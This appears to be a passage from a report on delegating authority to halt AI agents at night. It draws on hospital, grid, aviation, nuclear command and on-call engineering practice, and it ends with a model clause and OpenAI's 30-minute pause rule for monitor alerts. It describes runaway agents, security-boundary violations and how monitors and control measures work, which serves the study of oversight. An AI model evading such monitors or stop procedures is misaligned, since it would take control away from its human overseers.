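The argument holds only if needless stops do little harm. If a hospital agent that schedules drug doses overnight halts without warning, patients may miss medicines, and *S* may be as large as *M*. In that case the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, and a nurse with a vague suspicion should not switch the agent off for the whole building. Hospitals experienced a sudden stop in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Researchers led by Jeffrey Tully found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined.

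Making it safer to stop the agent would serve a hospital better than letting only a senior doctor stop it, because that doctor may also be asleep. If every ward has a printed list of the night's doses and enough staff to work from it, a nurse can take her own ward off the agent at little risk, and the duty doctor can decide about the rest. The same reasoning explains the last row of the mail-order company's table. Stopping the fraud agents with nothing in their place would let every stolen card through, so the company prepares fixed rules that hold large orders until morning.

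Power grids have a partial stop of this kind, called load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. On 14 August 2003, lines began to fail in Ohio. A US–Canadian task force concluded that, by 3:45 that afternoon, the only way to avert a blackout might have been to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did, and about 50 million people lost power. The main problem was that the local utility's operators didn't know how serious the situation was, because their alarm software had failed without their realizing it. But the task force also saw a problem with authority, and recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

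Restart authority also needs more care in these settings. If only one manager may restart the hospital's agent and she can't be reached, the wards have to work from paper until she can. A similar delay would be acceptable for an agent that handles refunds. Where a long outage does harm, there should also be a named backup who may restart the system, subject to the same checks.

### Authority that nobody uses

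People who have the right to stop a system may not use it. Airlines generally require pilots to break off a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable on its approach. A 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report on these "go-arounds" found that crews did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings ended safely, which is part of the problem, because crews learned from each one that they could ignore the rule. Breaking off a landing also has risks, but a rule that crews follow so rarely offers very little protection.

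The US Chemical Safety Board found the same weakness in its investigation of the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Workers there already had stop-work authority when they discovered a leaking pipe. Managers, engineers and firefighters gathered around it and tried to find the source of the leak while the unit kept running. More than two hours later the pipe ruptured and a cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped before it ignited or soon after. Some 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. In its 2015 final report, the board criticised a safety culture in which employees were reluctant to use their authority to stop work. With so many senior people at the pipe, a junior worker could easily assume that they had already decided whether to shut the unit down.

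Deference can be just as strong between two people. When a train driver collapsed near Waterfall in Australia in 2003, the guard had an emergency brake but did not pull it. Cost also discourages people from stopping a system, because the cost of a shutdown appears in the accounts the next day, while nobody can prove what a successful stop prevented. OpenAI's on-call staff may have felt some of these pressures when they let the test continue on 27 June, though OpenAI has not explained their reasoning.

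Counting how often staff stop the system can help a company tell whether they feel free to do so. In *Toyota Kata* (2009), Mike Rother describes a plant where workers normally pulled a cord to report problems about a thousand times a shift. When the number fell to 700, the plant's president called a meeting, because one explanation was that workers had stopped reporting problems. An operator whose night staff have not paused an agent in six months should likewise consider whether they are holding back. It can also promise them in writing that it will not discipline anyone for a needless stop made in good faith, and keep that promise when the first expensive one happens.

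### When the named person is asleep

The list also works only if the people on it are awake. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a week after receiving information that operators were sleeping in the control room. According to the order, control-room staff, including licensed operators, senior operators and shift supervisors, had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. The NRC concluded that shift management either knew and condoned this or should have known.

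Peach Bottom had enough authorised people, but a succession list that ran from the operator to the senior operator to the shift supervisor could have passed authority from one sleeping person to another. Someone outside the control room had to stop the reactors, and permission to restart them also had to come from outside. The first of the two reactors did not run again until 1989, after the NRC had approved it. This is a reason for anyone running AI agents to choose at least one successor from another team, under another manager.

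Shortly after midnight on 23 March 2011, only one controller was on duty in the tower at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. Two airliners with 165 people on board could not reach the tower by radio, and controllers at the regional radar centre telephoned it and got no answer. The pilots followed the procedure for an airport with no working tower, announced their positions by radio and landed safely. The tower controller, a supervisor with 20 years' experience who was working his fourth overnight shift in a row, later told the National Transportation Safety Board that he had fallen asleep.

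Nobody took over the controller's job that night. The planes landed safely because the pilots had a practised procedure for landing without him and there was little other traffic. The same day, the transportation secretary ordered a second controller for the airport's midnight shift. Three weeks later, after another controller fell asleep while a medical flight was trying to land at Reno, the Federal Aviation Administration added a second person to the midnight shift at 27 facilities that had been staffing it with one. It also raised the minimum rest between shifts from eight hours to nine.

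A second person is a sensible precaution in case the first is tired. The Peach Bottom case suggests that this helps less when both work the same exhausting rota and see each other doze without objecting.

### What the AI developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing severe risks from their models. The frameworks' decision-making rules deal mostly with whether to release or continue developing a model, and give much less guidance on halting a run at 3 a.m. None of these rules names a deputy or someone with authority to stop a system out of hours.

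Google DeepMind gives the least detail. The governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a single paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated" and mentions escalation procedures, but doesn't identify any role that may halt a model. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google (2026) is more specific about releases, which a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves. A council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board complements the launch reviews. A forum is a reasonable way to approve a launch, but it can't be reached overnight the way a person on call can.

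Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, names a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. To handle conflicts of interest, the governance section lets staff report violations to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. The section has no equivalent provision for when the officer is asleep or ill.

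According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended partly on what competitors do, although Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too. Either kind of pause would take weeks to decide on, so it would not help someone responding to a runaway agent.

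OpenAI publishes the most, in several documents that have to be read together. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives final decisions to "the CEO or a person designated by them". A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot block a decision, and the board may reverse one. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can fast-track a report, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with the leadership. Under this wording, the CEO could designate a deputy for the night, but the framework names no standing successor and sets no condition for transferring authority to one. In the same revision, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing by people and programs that try to defeat its safeguards.

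OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers incidents more directly. It mentions an incident response plan and teams that contain incidents, but again does not name who may order a halt. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how the company governs deployment.

OpenAI made the clearest grant of stop authority after the Hugging Face break-in. It now pages safety, security and research staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and those who respond may end the experiments concerned. Together with the 30-minute rule for alerts they cannot clear, this comes close to naming someone who can stop the system at night, though the authority belongs to whoever answers rather than to a named role with a successor.

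Responders also have better controls. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In July, shutting down all the related models took more than a week. But in the 30-minute example, the system would save less than 90 seconds.

It is less settled who may restart a system. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause or terminate activity, who may isolate systems and who may approve their restoration. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Once OpenAI decides who approves a restart, that person could check this documentation first.

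## Delegating the decision in advance: what nuclear command shows

A succession list names who acts when the usual person doesn't answer. The successor also has to know what she is allowed to do and how to tell when to take over. Governments with nuclear weapons have to plan for the possibility that the usual person might be dead, so they have worked on both problems since the 1950s.

A nuclear attack could require a decision and, within minutes, kill or cut off the person entitled to make it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records the timetable for a Soviet response that General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described in 1992. Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the military did not regard an attack as confirmed until radar had established the missiles'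 course, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took only 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to all the launch sites. Almost all of the time was spent understanding the attack and deciding what to do, and that time could run out while a leader was unreachable, for example during surgery.

### Always and never

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) describes an "always/never dilemma" central to nuclear command. A country wants to always be able to launch its weapons on a valid order, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy might strike first. It also wants nobody ever to launch one by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. If a weapon needs a code from the capital, a thief can't use it, but neither can a loyal officer if everyone who knew the code is dead. Feaver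 calls this failing "impotent" rather than merely failing safe.

Where a government strikes the balance depends largely on who controls the weapons. Under assertive control, leaders at the centre keep the decision and often the physical means of carrying it out, such as the codes. Under delegative control, they pass both to military commanders, who can then act without a new order. States have moved back and forth between the two, according to War on the Rocks, and the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* raises the possibility that some would loosen control as a crisis unfolds. Pre-delegation is a conditional form of delegative control.

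### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the mid-1950s President Dwight Eisenhower began to authorise commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, at first only for the air defence of US territory. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces how he extended this authority to other kinds of attack in May 1957 and then supervised the drafting of detailed instructions for more than two years. He repeatedly tightened the wording to avoid giving the military authority he had not intended.

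The authority went to a few very senior officers, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that has obtained many of the papers, he also insisted that the officers not pass the authority to subordinates without his specific approval.

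The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces the order that allowed the commander of Strategic Air Command to act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or someone empowered to act for him. The commander had to make sure he did not assume this authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. The section on retaliation applied when officers had authenticated an attack by set procedures and nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

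Under the order in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. He had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them all. This would be a weak safeguard on its own, because a broken network could cause the same silence as a destroyed government. But he also had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, which kept part of the response reversible.

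Eisenhower's officials also limited what a commander could do once he had the authority. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a 1957 draft that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, restricted their size and number to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the president. The limits varied with the harm at stake. In *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*, Bundy (1964) told President Lyndon Johnson that commanders could fire at incoming bombers or missile submarines without contacting him if waiting to reach him would make it impossible to prevent the attack. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, they had to make every effort to reach him. After an attack on US forces abroad, they had to make every effort to reach him that was consistent with preserving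 their command, and they could not strike the Soviet Union itself.

If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) published the record of a meeting on 14 October 1968 at which Johnson's advisers asked him to change these orders. "This was dangerous," his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. The next day Johnson approved a revision that allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. The revised orders took effect only after all the commanders had been briefed. The commanders with the largest nuclear responsibilities also had written arrangements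 for passing on their personal authority if they were unavailable.

Part of the problem was that the instructions stayed in force after the president who wrote them left office, and nothing in the arrangement forced a new president to decide afresh. On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and General Andrew Goodpaster briefed him on the contents of the president's emergency satchel. Burr (2020) notes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that one of the satchel's books set out the "existing advance authorizations". Kennedy let them continue, and Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 on the understanding that it was basically the same.

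### Letters in a submarine's safe

Each new British prime minister does have to decide afresh. According to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, only the prime minister can authorise the use of the country's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, he or she can name deputies to make the decision if the prime minister dies. In case an attack kills the deputies too, each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, which is kept sealed on board. When a prime minister leaves office, the old letters remain in force until the new ones arrive, and officials destroy the old ones unread.

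The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to place the submarine under an ally's command, or to use the commander's own judgement. Only the last delegates the decision. For the other three, the prime minister has decided in advance and leaves the commander to establish whether the conditions have arisen.

A submarine on patrol stays silent to avoid detection, so its commander cannot safely ask whether London has been destroyed. In *United Kingdom* (2019), Gower, a retired rear admiral who worked on the system, writes that the commander may open the letter only after a long process with many steps. He does not give the details, which are secret. In 1983, commanders of the older Polaris submarines could begin the procedure after an evident nuclear attack on Britain or after four hours without any naval transmissions from the country. Accounts of the present checks also mention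 whether the crew can still receive BBC Radio 4. The commander can take time because a submarine that the enemy cannot find will still be able to fire the next day.

The choice of deputy can matter as much as the procedure. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008), Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told the BBC that he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him. An enemy could not have known that, so deterrence may not have suffered, but a prime minister who wanted Healey to retaliate would not have had that wish carried out.

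### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built a communications system called Perimeter for the same emergency. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how leaders would have delegated the authority to launch. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If warning systems reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer by telephone and could issue a "preliminary command". This connected the channels for a launch order without giving one, and authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation later. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It could then fire special rockets that would transmit the launch order directly to the silos.

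The leaders could issue the preliminary command on uncertain evidence, because a false alarm would produce no explosions and therefore no launch. Dividing a decision this way is sensible when the person in charge may have only a few minutes, since she can use them to prepare a deputy instead of making an irreversible choice.

Experts disagree about whether the reserve post needed people. Korobushin said that the "Dead Hand", as he called it, was to be switched on only in a crisis, and that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would then trigger it without anyone pushing a button. RAND, the American research organisation, also describes it as automated and lists a false indication from it as one way an accidental war could start. Podvig, however, cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that describe an automatic mode only as an idea with too little support among the leadership,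 and he concludes that the system never operated that way. His account is more convincing because it rests on documents from the time, while Korobushin's survives as notes from a one-hour conversation.

A false alarm in September 1983 showed why the Soviet leadership might have wanted a person involved. On the night of the 26th, satellites reported several missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, correctly judged the alarm false and reported this to his superiors. Even if he had been wrong, under the procedure Podvig describes, no one would normally have ordered a launch until there were explosions.

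### Two people and a coded lock

Delegation gives more people authority, so governments limit what any one of them can physically do. Under a two-person rule, nobody can complete a critical step alone. Gower writes that in the British system, two operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage. Two officers on the submarine, neither of them the commander, then authenticate and decode it with separate sets of equipment. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a further "two-man rule" that involves the prime minister and a senior deputy in transmitting the order.

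The United States also fitted weapons near possible battlefields with coded locks called permissive action links. The weapon does not work until someone enters the right code, so central command transfers the ability to fire only when it releases that code. Someone who invents or misunderstands an order still cannot fire without the code. The British submarines have no such locks because their crews must be able to fire when nobody is left to send a code. They rely instead on the two-person procedures and the long checks before opening the letter.

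Feaver warns of a "paradox of control", in which locks can have the opposite of their intended effect. If leaders impose controls so tight that subordinates fear they cannot do their jobs, the subordinates have a reason to find workarounds that their superiors do not know about or understand. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, gave a disputed example in 2004, when he wrote that Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The US Air Force later denied ever using such a code. Similarly, an engineering team that needs two signatures to stop an AI agent might keep a shared administrator password to get around the rule.

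### When nobody knew who was in charge

At the March 1964 meeting where Johnson heard about the updated instructions, an aide noted who would decide if commanders could not reach the president. The vice president would take over, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands", meaning Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. The officials were thinking of the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the defence secretary. Confusion between that chain and the presidential line of succession became public 17 years later.

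On the afternoon of 30 March 1981, John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Reagan went into surgery under general anaesthetic. Vice President George H. W. Bush was flying over Texas in a plane with no secure voice link. At the White House, aides had papers ready to transfer presidential power under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which covers a president who cannot do his job, but nobody used them. Soon after four o'clock, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters "I am in control here, in the White House" pending Bush's return. He also said, wrongly, that the secretary of state was next in line after the vice president. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate came before him, and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, came before him in the military chain of command.

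Haig may have meant only that he was managing the crisis in the building. But Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded Haig and Weinberger in the Situation Room disagreeing about whether Weinberger had raised the alert level of the bomber forces. Meanwhile, the FBI had taken Reagan's clothes and belongings from the hospital as evidence, including the card he would have needed to identify himself when giving a nuclear order. Bush reached the White House at about seven that evening. For some hours the government had a valid line of succession, but no one had formally invoked it, and two cabinet members interpreted it differently.

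In January 2024 the US defense secretary's authority passed to his deputy, but she did not know why. Lloyd Austin had surgery for prostate cancer on 22 December 2023. According to The Washington Times (2025), he transferred "certain authorities" to his deputy, Kathleen Hicks, for about 36 hours without telling her the reason. On 1 January he went back to hospital with complications. According to the Reuters reporters Stewart and Ali, on the morning of 2 January he received medicines that could affect his thinking, but his authority passed to Hicks only at 2.22 that afternoon, and she did not learn that he was in hospital until 4 January. President Joe Biden did not know either.

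The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of Responsibilities and Actions Related to the Secretary of Defense's Hospitalizations* (2025) found that Austin had not informed the White House and Congress as required, according to ABC News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House about his health*. It made no medical judgement about whether he could have done his job that morning. CBS News reports that the review also found that Austin's intense privacy had affected events. One of its recommendations was to widen the group of people who must report that a senior official is in hospital, so that the decision to report would no longer be the patient's.

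The inspector general found no adverse consequences for military operations but concluded that the risks had been "increased unnecessarily", according to the Association of Defense Communities' *IG Releases Review of Austin Hospitalization* (2025). He made 20 recommendations on the flow of information and the transfer of authority, and Austin agreed with them. The absence of harm is weak reassurance because no crisis tested the transfer procedure in those two days, and a deputy who knows only that she is in charge may reasonably expect to be able to reach her superior by phone.

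### How far the comparison with AI goes

A nuclear launch is irreversible. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing where Feaver testified, the chairman, Bob Corker, said that nobody can revoke a launch order once the president has given it and officers have verified it. An agent stopped by mistake can usually be restarted in the morning, so stopping one requires much less evidence than launching a nuclear weapon. If a needless launch were a hundred times worse than a failure to retaliate, the formula that gave a threshold of about 2 per cent for stopping the refund agent would require a commander to be more than 99 per cent sure of an attack before launching.

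So an AI operator shouldn't copy the nuclear safeguards wholesale. A submarine commander has good reason to wait for hours and try every channel before treating silence as meaningful. If the warehouse supervisor did the same, the refunds would continue until morning. Feaver argues that removing people from the launch sequence would be "foolhardy in the extreme", but his reasons concern a weapon that can't be recalled after launch, and they don't rule out software that halts an agent automatically. The two-person rule and the coded lock are better suited to restarting an agent than to stopping it.

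Other lessons from nuclear command apply to AI systems with little change. The trigger should be something the deputy can observe, whereas Eisenhower's commanders had to judge "the urgency of time and circumstances" for themselves. The system must be able to recognise the deputy. Reagan's card went to the FBI with his clothes, and an engineer's only security key could just as easily be in her coat at home when her deputy needs to log in. The deputy also has to know that she now has authority, why she has it and whether the usual person can still help. An automatic alert when the engineer has not responded for five minutes would give the supervisor more information than Hicks had for two days.

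Military cyber defence lies between the two cases. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* compares it with Eisenhower's instructions and argues that defenders may need some authority in advance to act quickly enough. Leaders would be granting that authority "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". An AI operator has the same difficulty, but can reduce this uncertainty by delegating only the power to stop the system.

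### The case against delegating

Critics of nuclear pre-delegation fear that it makes accidents and misuse more likely. Feaver accepts that it might thwart an enemy's plans for a first strike, but warns that an officer might use a weapon without authority or in the confusion of battle. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear war more likely, even if neither side crosses a line the other has declared. Keeping forces ready for use at any moment means removing barriers that prevent mistakes.

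Delegation can also weaken political control. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that State and Defense officials discussed in 1958 whether keeping the decision in the president's own hands was a great political advantage. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, did not press the point, but he worried that the instructions would leak and that allies might try to restrict nuclear use or expel US forces. Eisenhower responded with secrecy. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one. When the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke about pre-delegation during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement, but Johnson did not correct the record. Voters therefore could not judge an arrangement that might have started a nuclear war.

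Defenders of delegation reply that reserving a decision for leaders does not ensure that they will be there to make it. Without instructions, a cut-off commander would have had to choose between doing nothing and acting without limits. The National Security Archive points out that presidents approved the instructions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out exchange. That argument is persuasive for the rules that kept a battle in Europe from leading automatically to strikes on the Soviet Union, but much less so for the orders Johnson inherited, under which an accident could have triggered a full attack on two countries.

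The objections to delegating in advance are easier to answer for an AI stop than for nuclear weapons. An accidental stop of the refund agents costs the company little. Misuse remains a real risk, since a disgruntled employee or an intruder could halt the business, and someone might block the engineer's phone so that the authority passes to an accomplice. A personal login and a log of every stop make misuse easier to trace. The managers lose control of one decision for a few hours and get it back when they answer. They have no reason to keep the arrangement secret from their own staff, who need to know about it.

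The objection still largely applies where stopping a system is dangerous, as with the hospital's drug-scheduling agent. In that case, the power delegated to the nurse should cover only the nurse's own ward.

### A model clause

The mail-order company could write the following for its warehouse supervisor.

> **Holder.** The warehouse supervisor on shift holds this authority when the on-call engineer does not respond. He uses his own login and may not pass the authority to anyone else. If he is off the floor, the shift deputy named on the rota holds it.
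>
> **Trigger.** The authority begins when the paging screen shows that the on-call engineer has not acknowledged a severe alert within five minutes. The paging system then shows the supervisor which alert went unanswered and whom it has tried to reach. He does not have to find out why she has not answered.
>
> **Scope.** He may stop any or all of the 17 complaint and stock agents. He may not restart them, change their instructions, delete their records or stop the fraud agents.
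>
> **End.** Each time, the authority ends when the on-call engineer has read the log and she and the supervisor have confirmed the handover in writing. This clause lapses on 31 May 2027, or when the head of operations leaves the post, unless the person then in charge signs it again.
>
> **Duty to report.** Within 15 minutes of a stop, he must telephone the head of operations and record what he saw, what he stopped and when. The on-call engineer must tell him before the shift if she expects to be out of reach, and any colleague who learns that she is ill must also tell him.

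The ban on passing on the authority follows Eisenhower's rule. It also prevents people from informally handing the authority to one another overnight until nobody knows who had the power to stop the agents. The deputy on the rota is a separate appointment, like the one the most important US commanders had in 1968. The last sentence of the clause comes from the Austin case, where everyone relied on the person who was ill to report the illness.

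The expiry date guards against instructions that nobody has reread. Software could enforce it, but requiring a signature makes a new head of operations review what the previous one allowed. By May the company may have given its stock agents the power to pay suppliers, and a sudden stop may cause more disruption than before. Whoever signs then should check whether 17 is still the right number and whether the supervisor can still log in.

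## Building the on-call and escalation chain

The model clause gives the warehouse supervisor his authority once the on-call engineer has left a severe alert unanswered for five minutes. This requires a paging system that calls the engineer, waits five minutes, and calls the supervisor if the engineer hasn't answered. Software companies have used systems like this for years to deal with failing websites, and much of what they have learned applies to AI agents too.

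### From the first page to the handover

Being on call means agreeing to be reachable for a set period and to start work within a set time. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its first book on reliability engineering, describes a primary responder who receives each page and, on many teams, a secondary responder who takes the pages the primary misses. Google can send one page by text message, email, app and automated phone call, so a responder can still notice it if one device is muted.

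The responder acknowledges a page by tapping a button or pressing a key. If she misses the deadline, the paging system automatically moves to the next step in the chain, so nobody has to decide whether a colleague is really absent. The mail-order company's chain might run like this.

| Minutes since the alert | What the paging system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Calls and texts the on-call engineer |
| 5 | Without an acknowledgement, calls the second engineer, in another city, and tells the warehouse supervisor that his authority has begun |
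| 10 | Without an acknowledgement from either of them, calls the head of operations |
| 15 | Applies the company's default on silence |

When an engineer acknowledges a page, the system should start a second timer, in case the engineer falls asleep again. If the engineer records no decision within, say, ten minutes, the system should page the next person.

Large incidents also need an incident commander, one person who coordinates the response and assigns tasks. Google recommends a formal procedure when an incident involves several teams, or when it is still unclear after some investigation how long it will last. *On-Call*, a chapter of a later Google workbook, describes how Evernote, a note-taking company, does this. The responder checks the incident against a short list of criteria. If it is severe enough, Evernote pages an incident manager and chooses one person to keep notes and another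 to handle communications.

A responder should stop a runaway agent before calling the commander, because the agent keeps acting while the team assembles. The commander may then be most useful in finding out what other teams already know. OpenAI's responders acted quickly on 5 July, but their leaders had not heard what colleagues had seen in May.

Google avoids night shifts where it can by splitting a rotation between two distant sites, each covering its own daytime. This takes extra coordination, since an incident can outlast a shift. In the workbook's example of a new team, the outgoing engineer emails a handover note and the next one reads it before doing anything else. A handover note for agents should list which ones are paused, which keys no longer work and who may restart what. If an incident is still open, the outgoing responder should stay in charge until the incoming one confirms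 in writing that they have taken over.

### Response times and team sizes

Google typically allows on-call staff five minutes to respond when users depend directly on a system and 30 minutes when the system is less urgent. The shorter limit follows from how much downtime a service is allowed. A service that has to be available 99.99 per cent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter, so a responder who takes 15 minutes to reach her laptop has exceeded the quarter's allowance before starting work.

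According to Google, a responder with a five-minute limit must stay within arm's reach of a charged, logged-in laptop with a network connection, cannot travel, and has to coordinate closely with the secondary responder. With 30 minutes, she can run a quick errand without arranging cover. If an operator sets a five-minute limit but lets its responder travel, the limit is 30 minutes in practice.

Google limits on-call duty to a quarter of an engineer's time. With a primary and a secondary on call every week, a team at one site needs at least eight engineers, each on duty one week in four. Teams split between two sites need about six at each.

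Google also allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because it found that one takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a report. This limit gives a rough idea of how many agents one responder can cover. If each agent causes one serious incident every 30 days, at a random time, then 120 agents cause two per shift on average, and about a third of shifts exceed the limit. Google wants the typical shift to have no incidents, which on the same assumptions means no more than about 41 agents.

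Few mail-order companies can spare eight engineers. Google suggests that two related teams can act as each other's secondary, but this only helps companies that have two such teams. Google's engineers have to repair the service, whereas the person who answers a page about an agent may only have to stop it. Someone already at work, such as the warehouse supervisor, can do that with a login and an hour's training. If the agent is in a safe state, the repair can wait until morning.

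### What being on call does to sleep

Between 17 and 25 per cent of workers in Australia, the United States and Europe do some on-call work, according to estimates in *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep*. Their sleep suffers even on nights when nobody calls. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about whether a call will come and what it will involve, and to worry about missing it.

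A small laboratory experiment supports this. In *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, researchers told people at bedtime that they were on call. These people woke more often and spent less of the night asleep than in the control condition, whether or not the researchers played any sounds. Their own sleep ratings did not show the difference, so a manager who asks responders how they slept might not discover a problem.

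Studies of people at work have found similar effects. The review *On-call work and health* describes a study in which 198 American train engineers kept logs for 14 days. They had more trouble falling and staying asleep when they were on call. In *On-Call Duty Effects on Sleep-State Physiological Stability in Male Medical Interns*, stable sleep made up 15 per cent of the interns' sleep on their on-call night, compared with 28 per cent the night before. The study included only 13 interns. Calls probably woke some of them, so the drop does not measure the effect of worry alone.

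Researchers have learned more from laboratory studies about waiting for a call than about answering one. In each of the three Australian experiments behind *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?*, 24 people were on call for two nights, but the researchers called them only after a full eight hours in bed. In a small 2006 study by Adam Wertz, Kenneth Wright and colleagues, volunteers did simple sums worse in the first minutes after waking from a night's sleep than after 26 hours awake.

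So a responder's first task should be something she can do half asleep, such as pressing a stop button, rather than judging whether 40 refunds are legitimate. The 15 minutes allowed in the earlier example for understanding the problem may not be enough for someone who has just woken up.

Operators can also limit how often each person is on call. Google compensates on-call work with time off or cash and caps that compensation, which discourages engineers from taking too many shifts for the money.

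### How often the chain fails

Suppose three responders are paged in turn, each has five minutes to answer, and each misses 10 per cent of pages. If they miss pages independently, the chance that all three miss the same alert is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. With one severe alert a week, that would happen about once in 19 years, and the operator would find out after 15 minutes that nobody had answered.

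If there is also a 2 per cent chance that something stops the page from reaching any of them, such as a fault at the paging service, the chance that nobody answers becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. With one severe alert a week, an alert would go unanswered about once a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so adding people would barely reduce it.

| Chain | Chance that nobody answers | Minutes until the last deadline |
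|---|---|---|
| One person, one paging service | 11.8% | 5 |
| Two people, one paging service | 3.0% | 10 |
| Three people, one paging service | 2.1% | 15 |
| Four people, one paging service | 2.0% | 20 |
| Two people, two separate paging services | 1.0% | 10 |
| Three people, two separate paging services | 0.14% | 15 |

The last two rows assume that the second service also fails 2 per cent of the time, independently of the first, and that every page goes out through both. Pages sent to two people through two services go unanswered half as often as pages sent to four people through one service, and the operator finds out in half the time.

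People can share a cause of failure too. Suppose that on one night in 20, such as a public holiday, each of the three responders has a 50 per cent chance of missing a page, and on other nights about 8 per cent. Each still misses about 10 per cent of pages on average, but all three miss the same page 0.67 per cent of the time, almost seven times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Responders who share a time zone, a phone network or a Christmas party are more likely to miss the same page, so the second engineer lives in another city and the supervisor works in another department.

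A longer chain can also leave the agent running for longer. In the earlier example of a 30-minute stop, the stages other than acknowledgement took 25 minutes in total. If the company can recall a refund for up to 40 minutes, that leaves 15 minutes for someone to answer, enough to try three people for five minutes each. By the time the system called a fourth person, it would be too late to recall the first refunds.

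### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a deadline for its own responders. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

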